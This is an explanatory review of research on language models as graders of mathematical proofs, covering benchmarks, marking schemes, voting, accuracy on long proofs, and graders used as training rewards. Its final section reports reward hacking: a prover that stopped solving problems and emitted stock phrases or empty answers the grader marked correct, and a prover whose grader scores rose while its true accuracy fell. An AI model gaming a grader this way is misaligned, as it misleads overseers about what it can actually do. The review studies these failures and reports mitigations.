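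A marking scheme also changes the best way to choose among several proofs. When o4-mini graded without a reference solution or marking scheme, comparing proofs in pairs found better ones than scoring each separately. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and choosing by ProofGrader's scores found better proofs than either a knockout tournament or one in which every proof met every other. Experts gave the proofs chosen by ProofGrader 4.14 points on average, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs and 2.48 for those chosen by pass-or-fail verdicts. The scheme gives o3 a basis for scoring one flawed proof above another, which it otherwise gets only by comparing them.

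### When the humans used a different scheme

One problem with these results is that the experts and the models used the same schemes. A grader that follows the experts' scheme will agree with them more often because it divides up the points the same way, even if it finds no more errors. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 newly generated schemes for the same problems. Its scores then agreed less well with the experts', even though the experts had been free to depart from the original schemes. Some of the benefit of a scheme therefore comes from dividing up the points as the experts do.

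Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, provide evidence that schemes help for other reasons too. (This is a different group from the Mahdavi and colleagues of earlier sections.) They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO that MathArena's judges had already scored with schemes of their own. Gemini had to produce its own scheme, in five steps:

1. It sorts reference solutions from an online forum into groups by approach.
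2. It picks the group most similar to the proof it is grading.
3. It breaks the reference solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof and for contradictions with the reference, and awards points by the scheme.

Only the second and fifth steps depend on the proof, so the other three need to run only once per problem.

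Given only the problem and the proof, Gemini agreed with the judges at a weighted kappa of 0.36. Adding a reference solution raised this to 0.42, and the basic five-step procedure raised it to 0.67. The best version, which awards points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference by any route, reached 0.73. The judges hadn't used Gemini's schemes, so a shared scheme can't explain the improvement. Extra computation doesn't explain it either, because averaging several single-step gradings brought no consistent gain.

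The marking scheme mainly helped with partial credit. Without it, Gemini almost never gave a score below 3, so a worthless proof and a half-finished one got similar marks. It was still good at separating complete proofs, which the judges gave 6 or 7, from the rest. This suggests that a reference solution and marking scheme matter much less to someone who only needs to know whether a proof is complete.

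### Verdicts without a reference

Two studies from 2026 tested verdicts on the same collection, IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues built from human gradings of Google's internal models. It contains 1,000 proofs for 30 hard problems, with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. In the official test, where the grader is given neither, o3 put only 54.0% of proofs in the right band. Luong and colleagues' own proof grader is given both and closely matches human averages, but their results don't show how much of that match is due to the materials and how much to the averaging.

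Naik and colleagues also withheld the reference and the scheme, because mathematicians working on new problems have neither. They used proofs from three olympiad collections, including IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench, and tried three prompts. Averaged over the collections and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt that required a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, far more than the gap between the best and worst graders. Accuracy fell because GPT-5.2 started rejecting sound proofs, not because it became worse at finding errors. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader working one step at a time can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

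Prompts mattered less in Ma and colleagues' experiment. When o3 had both the reference solution and the marking scheme, changing from the flexible instruction to a strict one raised its error only from 0.96 to 1.10 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did slightly better with the strict one. The wording may have had less effect because a marking scheme already sets how harsh the grader should be, though the two studies used different prompts.

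Small models had a different weakness. They accepted too many flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues read some of GPT-OSS-120B's false passes and found two recurring causes. In some cases, the grader repeated a faulty step and endorsed it. For example, one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the same combination and called it correct. In other cases, the proof left out an essential argument, and the grader supplied its own and passed the proof.

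The second cause is more encouraging than the first, because a grader that can fill a gap has enough information to report it. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts uses this by instructing the grader to try to repair the proof and to fail it if any repair was necessary.

This was one of twelve prompts that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found by trial and error on 140 flawed proofs. GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of the prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models can already find the errors if they are prompted in the right way.

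That may be too optimistic. Twelve prompts give the grader twelve chances to find each error, and with some of them it wrongly failed up to 37.3% of sound proofs. Qwen3.5-35B found only 90 of the 140 errors with the same prompts. GPT-OSS-120B also decided for itself whether an error it had reported matched the one on the list.

### Cheap graders with a reference

Grayzel used the proofs from IMO-GradingBench too, but included the reference solution and withheld only the marking scheme. The graders could give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass. These are the results on a sample of 200 proofs:

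| Grader | Agreement with the human verdict | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0.00 | $0.00 |

GPT-OSS-120B matched Opus at about a hundredth of the cost, but it probably isn't better than Opus. Grayzel ran the cheap models four times and Opus only once. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.5% in its best run and 85.1% on average. Allowing for sampling error, Grayzel claims only that GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are less than 5 points worse than the frontier models.

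The ranking of the cheap models also changed between tests. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led with 87.3% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.2%. When Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench, Gemma had the highest kappa of the three and DeepSeek the lowest. Anyone choosing a cheap grader would need to test it on proofs similar to their own.

More reasoning helped some models but not others. On an earlier sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning effort to 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well at both settings Grayzel tried, although the higher setting cost four times as much.

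With a reference, GPT-OSS-120B's results on the full collection correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 85%. Naik and colleagues tested it without one, and their weakest grader reached 76.6%, so GPT-OSS-120B scored at least that. If the two studies were otherwise comparable, the reference would have improved its balanced accuracy by at most about 9 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different pass marks and Naik and colleagues averaged over other collections and prompts. Still, a gain of this size would fit the *RefGrader* result that Gemini could recognise complete proofs without help.

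### Voting among graders

Because cheap graders cost so little, several can grade every proof and vote. On the sample of 200, a majority vote of the three cheap models did no better than GPT-OSS-120B alone, although Grayzel had expected it to be the safest choice. The voting rule affected the type of mistake more than the number. On the full collection, the majority accepted 91% of the sound proofs, but about a quarter of the proofs it accepted were flawed. When all three graders had to agree, they accepted only 78% of the sound proofs, and about one in seven of the proofs they accepted was flawed.

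One in seven accepted proofs was flawed, which is a lot for the strictest rule in the study. But 32 of these 45 flawed proofs had human scores of 4 or 5. The graders couldn't give those scores, so they had to choose between 1 and a passing 6. Only 13 of the accepted proofs, about 4%, had human scores of 3 or less. Some of the human scores may also be wrong. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier scores and agreed with the cheap graders on 10 of them.

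So unanimous graders rarely accept a proof that is mostly wrong. That may be good enough for comparing provers, but a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem can't use a proof with a real gap, even if it would earn 5 points at an olympiad.

Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes, but o3 mostly repeated its mistakes across readings of the Open Proof Corpus. On ProofBench, taking the median of five readings with both a reference solution and a marking scheme lowered o3's average error only from 0.98 to 0.93 points. In the *RefGrader* experiments on a second set of proofs, repeating one workflow also had little effect, but averaging the scores from four different workflows raised the correlation with human scores from 0.73, for the best single workflow, to 0.80.

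GPT-OSS-120B is a partial exception. Its agreement with humans rose from 85.1% to 88.8% when it graded each proof three times and a proof passed only if it was passed all three times. Many of its false passes must have been chance errors that it didn't repeat every time.

Naik and colleagues varied the prompts so that a single model would make different mistakes. Their final grader calls the model twelve times per proof. Five calls use the same general prompt, and the other seven each use a specialised one, such as checking that the proof applies its theorems correctly. The proof passes if at least eight calls accept it. If all five general calls accept a flawed proof, at least three specialised calls must also accept it for it to pass. A sound proof can still pass despite four false alarms.

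On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored with a single call. Its verdicts also became more stable, with the same verdict three times in a row on 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8%. The ProofBench result is more convincing than the one on IMO-GradingBench, because Claude Code had used proofs from IMO-GradingBench to develop the prompts.

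### Planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about graders with a reference and a marking scheme. They built Trojan-Bench by inserting errors by hand into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, whereas most collections contain whatever mistakes the provers happened to make. They chose a target score at random, then added errors that would lose the right number of points under MathArena's marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common error, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts scored each of the 48 resulting solutions.

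The experts' weighted kappa with each other was 0.76. With the reference and the scheme, every model scored below 0.70, a threshold sometimes used in educational testing that the researchers therefore treat as the minimum for automated scoring. Without these materials, no model scored above 0.53. When models graded each solution once with full materials, the smallest average error was 1.36 points, more than twice the 0.62 points by which the experts differed.

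Grayzel and Ospanov and colleagues both tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Grayzel found that a cheap grader equalled the frontier, with a kappa of 0.72, which looks much better than the result above. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weighted kappa on Trojan-Bench reached 0.66 after a majority vote of sixteen readings, and its ordinary kappa in Grayzel's tests ranged from 0.61 to 0.74. The two statistics aren't equivalent, but the researchers differ more in how they judge them. Grayzel follows a common convention that calls values above 0.6 "substantial" agreement, while Ospanov and colleagues compare theirs with 0.70 and with the experts.

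Trojan-Bench is still the harder test for most models, partly because graders must give an exact score, and they have the most trouble with partial credit. Giving 5 points to a proof that deserves 2 is a serious error on Trojan-Bench, whereas both scores would count as fails on Grayzel. Because the target scores were random, many of the solutions should also fall in the middle of the scale, where most of Grayzel's false passes came from. The planted errors are also subtle and sit inside a solution that a competent mathematician wrote.

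The test has only six problems, with about eight solutions each, so a grader that misunderstands one problem can misgrade about a sixth of the solutions. With 48 solutions, kappa is uncertain by about ±0.1, so the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.66 and the experts' 0.76 could be partly luck. Most of the other models are too far behind the experts for luck to explain the gap.

Having the reference solution and marking scheme made every grader less generous on ProofBench, but seems to have had the opposite effect on Trojan-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, overmarked the Trojan-Bench solutions by more than a point with these materials and undermarked them by about half a point without. The likely reason is that each of these solutions is an altered copy of a correct one, so a grader that compares it with the reference finds agreement almost everywhere.

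Some models graded better without the reference solution and marking scheme. Qwen3.5-27B's weighted kappa on single readings was 0.29 with them and 0.45 without. Ospanov and colleagues looked at several such cases among smaller models and found that the models often couldn't follow the reference and made things up instead. A reference can also make a grader too harsh. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes penalised correct proofs for taking an unusual approach.

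To improve the scores, Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader, which treats the eight possible scores as competing options. For each score, the model writes the best justification it can. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates from 1 to 5 how fair the score is. The program tries each score once and then decides which to examine again by calculating

average rating of the score + c × √(2 ln t / n)

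where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the program has already examined that score. The first term favours scores with good ratings, and the second favours scores that it has rarely examined. The constant c sets the balance between the two. This is a standard method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others.

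With full materials, switching from a majority vote with ProofGrader's prompt to MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. MABGrader brought the two weaker graders closer to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but no grader using it exceeded the 0.66 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already reached by voting.

### Problems without a known solution

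ProofGrader, the *RefGrader* workflows and MABGrader all need an existing reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of MABGrader and say that writing a good marking scheme without a reference is an open problem.

For a problem that nobody has solved, the relevant results are therefore those from graders that saw only the problem and the proof. Their verdicts were fairly accurate. Naik and colleagues' balanced accuracies are broadly in line with those of the best models on the Open Proof Corpus. Their scores were much less reliable, on both ProofBench and Trojan-Bench. A verdict from such a grader is of some use, but a score of 3 or 4 is weak evidence of how close a failed proof came to working.

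Even these results may be too favourable, because most of the problems have published solutions that the graders could have seen in training. The provers on ProofBench did worse on problems released after their training data ended, which suggests that familiarity helps models write proofs, and it may also help them grade proofs. IMO-GradingBench is less exposed to this because past IMO medallists wrote 18 of its 30 problems for the test, and Luong and colleagues altered another six.

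An obvious remedy is to have the grader solve the problem first and use its own solution as the reference. Ospanov and colleagues suggest a version in which the model first outlines the proof it expects. But a model can do this only for problems it can solve, and its solution might take a different approach from the proof being graded. *RefGrader* argues that solving a problem one way doesn't enable a model to judge how much progress a proof has made using another approach. The grader's solution might also contain the same mistake as the proof, and comparing the two would then make the mistake look correct.

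Extra training hasn't solved the problem so far. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen models to grade proofs with planted errors. The larger model's weighted kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, it rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance. Both models had their reasoning switched off, so stronger graders might gain more.

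Naik and colleagues' twelve-call grader is the clearest improvement that doesn't need a reference solution. But developing it required several hundred human-graded proofs, and the tests so far cover only olympiad problems.

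## Finding the faulty step as the reasoning grows longer

Olympiad proofs are short, but a research proof can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and a grader gets a new chance to make a mistake at every one. Suppose a grader wrongly flags a sound step with probability a, and one flagged step is enough to fail the proof. If its mistakes are independent, it passes a sound proof of n steps with probability

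(1 − a)^n

A grader that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 correct steps will pass a correct 100-step proof about 90% of the time and a correct 1,000-step proof about 37% of the time.

| Steps in the sound proof | 1 false alarm per 10,000 steps | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

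If a sound proof gets ten times longer, the grader has to raise a tenth as many false alarms per step to pass it at the same rate. One of the proofs that OpenAI released in autumn 2026 is 1,147 pages long. If it has ten steps to a page and every step is sound, a grader with one false alarm per 1,000 steps would pass it about once in 100,000 readings.

A grader's mistakes aren't independent. A grader that misreads a definition may flag every step that uses it, so ten false alarms can fall in one proof instead of ten. The formula is therefore too pessimistic when *a* is an average over many proofs. Related mistakes are also harder to remove. If mistakes were independent, rereading every flagged step would cut false alarms from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but a grader that misread a definition once will probably misread it again. On the Open Proof Corpus, o3 mostly repeated its mistakes.

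The arithmetic is different for flawed proofs. Suppose a proof has exactly one flaw, which the grader overlooks with probability m. The proof passes only if the grader also raises no false alarm on the other steps, so the chance of a false pass is

m × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

If m is 20% and a is one in 1,000, the grader passes 19.8% of flawed 10-step proofs but only 7.4% of flawed 1,000-step proofs. The extra rejections are all for errors that don't exist, though they make the grader look better at rejecting flawed proofs. Researchers therefore have to check which step a grader objects to in order to see whether it can handle longer proofs. They also have to test whether m itself rises as the text around the flaw grows, because the formula can't be used to determine that.

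### Short solutions by weak provers

In ProcessBench, a test from December 2024, a grader names the first wrong step, if there is one, in each of 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Up to five experts checked each candidate solution, and Zheng and colleagues kept it only if three agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Those that remain are probably easier to grade than average, which would raise the graders' scores.

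The best grader was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Its F1 averaged 87.9, compared with 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open model, and 61.9 for GPT-4o. These graders are now history, and so are the provers. The breakdown of o1-mini's results is still informative:

| Problems | Steps in flawed solutions | First error found | Steps in sound solutions | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
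| GSM8K | 5.3 | 88.9% | 5.1 | 97.9% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 83.5% | 6.0 | 95.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 80.2% | 8.7 | 95.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 74.8% | 7.4 | 91.7% |

By the formula for sound proofs, these acceptance rates correspond to about 4 to 12 false alarms per 1,000 steps. If its mistakes were independent, o1-mini would accept a sound 100-step proof 31% to 66% of the time at those rates.

o1-mini found fewer errors as the problems got harder, but the solutions mostly got longer too. The two olympiad sets separate these causes a little. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions are slightly shorter than flawed OlympiadBench ones, and o1-mini still found fewer of their errors, so length can't be the whole explanation. QwQ-32B-Preview's results on sound solutions point the other way. It accepted 68.0% of those from Omni-MATH but only 54.6% of the longer ones from OlympiadBench. That gap is too large to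 be chance, although the two sets may differ in other ways.

ProcessBench can't show much about long arguments because most of its solutions have fewer than ten steps. A large share of the errors also come early, typically within the first six steps on the olympiad problems.

A grader can also identify the faulty step without understanding what is wrong with it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a grader that found the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but gave 22 as the corrected answer, when the right answer was 12. The paper's remedy is to give credit only if the grader's correction also leads to a valid solution.

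### Long chains with false starts

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, February 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests graders on the long chains of reasoning that models write before they answer. Its 1,236 chains come from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They average 4,418 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest has 13,246. Slightly under half are about mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning.

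GPT-4 divided each chain into an average of sixteen sections, and human experts marked the ones that contained errors. The graders had to list every flawed section. Recall is the share of flawed sections that the grader found, and precision is the share of flagged sections that were flawed. F1 combines precision and recall here, which it does not do on ProcessBench.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | F1 |
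|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 |

o1-mini beat GPT-4o easily on ProcessBench and lost to it just as clearly here. He and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no advantage as graders, but this probably says more about the early ones, or about this kind of text, than about reasoning models in general. A finished solution contains only what the prover stands by. A chain of reasoning also contains guesses that the prover later drops, and the researchers judged 27% of the reasoning redundant. A grader that ignores a mistake because the prover went on to repair it would lose points for overlooking a flawed section.

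The graders' F1 fell as the chains grew longer, and was markedly lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step, performed more consistently across lengths. He et al. attribute this to the way these models work through a chain one section at a time. However, the best of them reached an F1 of only 29.2, well below GPT-4-turbo's.

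The drop in F1 on longer chains may reflect difficulty rather than length, because the researchers didn't hold difficulty fixed and harder problems tend to produce longer chains. F1 can also fall with length even if the grader gets no worse. If flawed sections are rarer in longer chains, a larger share of the grader's flags will be false alarms, just as a larger share of the proofs it passes are flawed when sound proofs are rare.

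### Olympiad answers by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much stronger provers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 80 problems from recent olympiads, and the researchers kept 200 answers with 1,860 steps. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a grader can't pass by recognising a final number. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the steps, and marked a step as flawed if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own logic was valid.

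Only 42 of the 200 answers were sound throughout. The table shows how seven of the 29 graders did when they judged every step. An answer passes if the grader accepts all of its steps. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how often the first step the grader flagged was the first flawed step.

| Grader | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps caught | Sound answers passed | Flawed answers failed | First flaw located |
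|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 51.3% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 90.5% | 75.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.7% | 51.3% |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 97.6% | 70.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% | 6.3% |

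The weaker graders accept nearly everything. GPT-4.1 passes 41 of the 42 sound answers, but it also passes about 80% of the flawed ones.

The stronger graders are better at failing flawed answers than at locating the error. GPT-5 failed 148 of the 158 flawed answers, but in 41 of those the first step it objected to was not the first flawed one. It had either flagged a sound step or missed the original error and flagged a later step that depended on it. The flawed answers contain about five flawed steps each, because an error invalidates the steps that depend on it. A grader therefore has several chances to reach the right verdict, but it would have only one in a long proof with a single isolated gap.

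These results also allow a rough test of the independence assumption. The answers average 9.3 steps, and from that average the formula predicts how often each grader should pass a sound answer.

| Grader | Sound steps accepted | Predicted share of sound answers passed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 31% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 58% | 86% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 63% | 90% |
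| o4-mini | 97.5% | 79% | 98% |

All four graders pass far more sound answers than predicted, so their false alarms must be concentrated in relatively few answers. Many are probably in flawed answers, where a grader that has found a real error may then flag sound steps nearby. The 1,000-step figure of 37% is therefore too low for a grader whose average false alarm rate is one in 1,000. How much too low depends on how its false alarms cluster in long proofs, which nine-step answers can't show.

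More reasoning improved grading more than repeated readings did. When Pandit and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its ProcessBench-style F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The score of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over up to sixteen low-effort readings by the smaller model brought almost no gain. This matters for long proofs because a grader with a fixed amount of reasoning has less for each step as the number of steps grows.

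The researchers also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own answers. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, though, because a grader that accepts every step without reading it is right on exactly the steps that were written correctly, which makes the two shares equal.

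All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) still used Hard2Verify, running GPT-5.4-mini on it with a rewritten version of each proof as one of the inputs.

### How visible reasoning changes a verdict

Longer reasoning gives a grader more to check, but it also gives the prover more room to be persuasive. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked graders whether an answer was correct, first showing them only the answer and then adding the prover's reasoning. Despite the title, the experiment didn't vary the length of the reasoning.

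The table shows what percentage of wrong answers five of the graders each accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. These percentages are calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all answers.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
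| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When Qwen3-8B was the prover, its reasoning misled the weak graders but helped two of the strong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, presumably because the mistakes were visible in the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the prover, its reasoning misled every grader, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted 12% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. So a grader that benefits from reading a weak prover's reasoning may do much worse with a strong prover's.

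The effect was smaller for mathematics, where a grader can check the steps itself. On a set of 140 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer when it was not shown the reasoning and six when it was. Qwen3-8B, grading its own answers, accepted 37 wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it.

These results probably overstate the problem for proof graders. Tu and colleagues required a verdict with no reasoning beforehand, whereas graders in Hard2Verify were prompted to give their reasoning on each step before the verdict. Many of the questions also depend on obscure facts, such as who appears in a music video. A grader that doesn't know the answer has little to judge by except how convincing the reasoning sounds.

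In another experiment, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as facts about the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water. GPT-4o's overall pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to under 2% in both cases. The statements don't affect whether the answer is right, so the graders must have been reacting to the quality of the writing. Most graders also reacted less to statements at the end, which would be a serious weakness when grading a proof whose error comes late.

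### Whether length itself is to blame

None of these experiments changes the length of a proof while keeping its difficulty the same. In ProcessBench and DeltaBench, harder problems mostly have longer solutions, so when graders do worse as difficulty increases, they also do worse as length increases.

Difficulty can matter a great deal even when the number of steps barely changes. The Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench average about eight steps, and the Hard2Verify answers about nine. Yet Llama-3.3-70B's F1 for finding the first error was 43.0 on the Omni-MATH problems and only 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Steps may be longer in Hard2Verify, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the drop. Better provers make subtler mistakes, and that alone can cause a grader to fail on a short proof.

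This doesn't show that length is harmless. A direct test would take a proof with one known error and produce longer versions by spelling out routine steps or adding sound lemmas. The error and the mathematics needed to recognise it would stay the same, so any fall in the detection rate would be due to length. The test would also need to vary the error's position, because a grader may read the beginning more carefully than the end. Tu and colleagues' inserted statements come closest, but they lengthened the reasoning by only a few sentences and also made it less coherent.

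### Cutting the work into small checks

Evaluators usually deal with length by splitting a long grading task into shorter ones. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), for example, AI agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research, and o3-mini grades their work against thousands of separate criteria. The grader checks one narrow criterion at a time, so it can devote all of its reasoning to that criterion.

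Hard2Verify provides some evidence that strong graders find the first flawed step more often when they judge every step. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first flawed step, it found it in 62.7% of the flawed answers. When they asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejection, that figure rose to 67.7%, and GPT-5 also passed more of the sound answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose by 10 points with the same change. But several weaker models did worse with verdicts on every step, so the method needs a grader that can judge a single step reasonably well.

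Recent graders handle separate criteria accurately. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports results on 2,586 criteria, 411 about the process and 2,175 about the outcome. Running on Claude Fable 5.1, its grader agreed with the reference verdicts on 97% of them, wrongly awarding 38 and wrongly withholding 40. It did almost as well with Gemini 3.7 Flash, at a cost of $59.79 instead of $414.70. Even a narrow question can require a lot of reading, since the run with Claude Fable 5.1 took in about 40,000 tokens per criterion.

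This accuracy is more adequate for computing a score than for checking a proof. If a grader misjudges three criteria out of 100, the total is off by at most three points, and often by less because errors in opposite directions cancel. But a proof is correct only if every part is correct. With Claude Fable 5.1, the grader recognised about 95% of the criteria that had been met. If a sound proof had to satisfy 20 criteria of similar difficulty, and the errors were independent, it would pass only about 36% of the time. The pass rate would be higher if the errors clustered, but splitting a proof into more checks still creates more chances for false alarms. A strict step-by-step prompt had already led GPT-5.2 to reject many sound proofs.

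The more basic limitation is that a proof can fail even when every part of it passes. A lemma might be proved for positive integers and then applied to all integers. Separate checks can miss this error because the lemma's proof is valid and the later step cites an established result. Two lemmas can also rely on each other, or a symbol can change meaning between chapters. The proof might also establish something slightly different from its stated theorem.

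A missing case is especially awkward because there is no concrete step to mark as wrong, according to Hard2Verify's instructions to its human experts. One grader in that study accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that split the possibilities into cases but missed one. The DeltaBench graders had a related weakness. They were generally best at recognising calculation errors, which occur in one place, and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3's F1 was 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

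Checking the connections between parts, as well as the parts themselves, can catch some of these errors. Each grader would need the exact statement of every earlier result its part uses, including the conditions, and would have to confirm that those conditions hold. Another grader could read only the statements and check that they cover every case, avoid circular reasoning and together imply the theorem. This works best when the proof states its lemmas precisely and lists what depends on what. Otherwise, a grader has to look for hidden dependencies, and a proof in 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts to compare. Someone also has to divide the proof correctly. If a model does this and omits a condition when restating a lemma, the graders will check a different proof from the original.

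## A grader used as the training signal

The graders discussed so far read proofs by models that had not been trained to satisfy them. In reinforcement learning with a grader, the prover writes several attempts at a problem, the grader scores each one, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. A false pass does more harm here than in a one-off test, because it teaches the prover to write more proofs with the same flaw.

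A small calculation shows how this affects the grader's accuracy. Suppose 30% of the prover's proofs are sound, 65% have ordinary flaws and 5% have a kind of flaw that the grader usually misses. The grader passes 90% of the sound proofs, 10% of the ones with ordinary flaws and 90% of the ones with the other kind. If each round of training makes a kind of proof more or less common in proportion to how often it passes, the mix changes as follows:

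| Stage | Sound | Ordinary flaws | Usually missed flaws | Flawed proofs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 65% | 5% | 16% |
| After one round | 71% | 17% | 12% | 43% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 2% | 14% | 79% |

The prover does improve, but the grader misses most of its remaining flaws. The grader's balanced accuracy on the prover's output falls from 87% to 56%, even though the grader has not changed and would still score 87% on ordinary proofs.

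In this example, proofs with missed flaws never overtake sound proofs because the grader passes both equally often. If it passed every proof with a missed flaw but still only 90% of the sound ones, the ratio of flawed to sound proofs would grow by 11% a round, and the two would be equally common after about 17 rounds. A short training run could therefore look safe when a longer one would not.

### Empty answers that earned a reward

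In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case from one of their training runs. The grader, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, only had to compare the prover's answer with a reference answer. The prover stopped solving problems and instead wrote stock phrases that announce a solution, and the grader kept marking them correct.

The researchers then tried ten empty answers, some of them single punctuation marks, on a range of graders. On one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted the most successful empty answer 28.9% of the time and o1 accepted it 3.4% of the time. On another set, o1 accepted the same answer 10.8% of the time. Majority voting didn't reliably help, but adding training examples did. The researchers trained a small grader on 160,000 examples plus 20,000 opening sentences taken from model-written solutions and labelled as wrong.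 It accepted almost none of the empty answers and still agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.90.

Another remedy is to constrain the prover's training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small grader gave rising scores to a prover trained on school mathematics, even though the prover's real accuracy peaked early. Penalizing either the prover's distance from its starting model or the size of the training gradients prevented most of this, and the gradient penalty also led to better final results.

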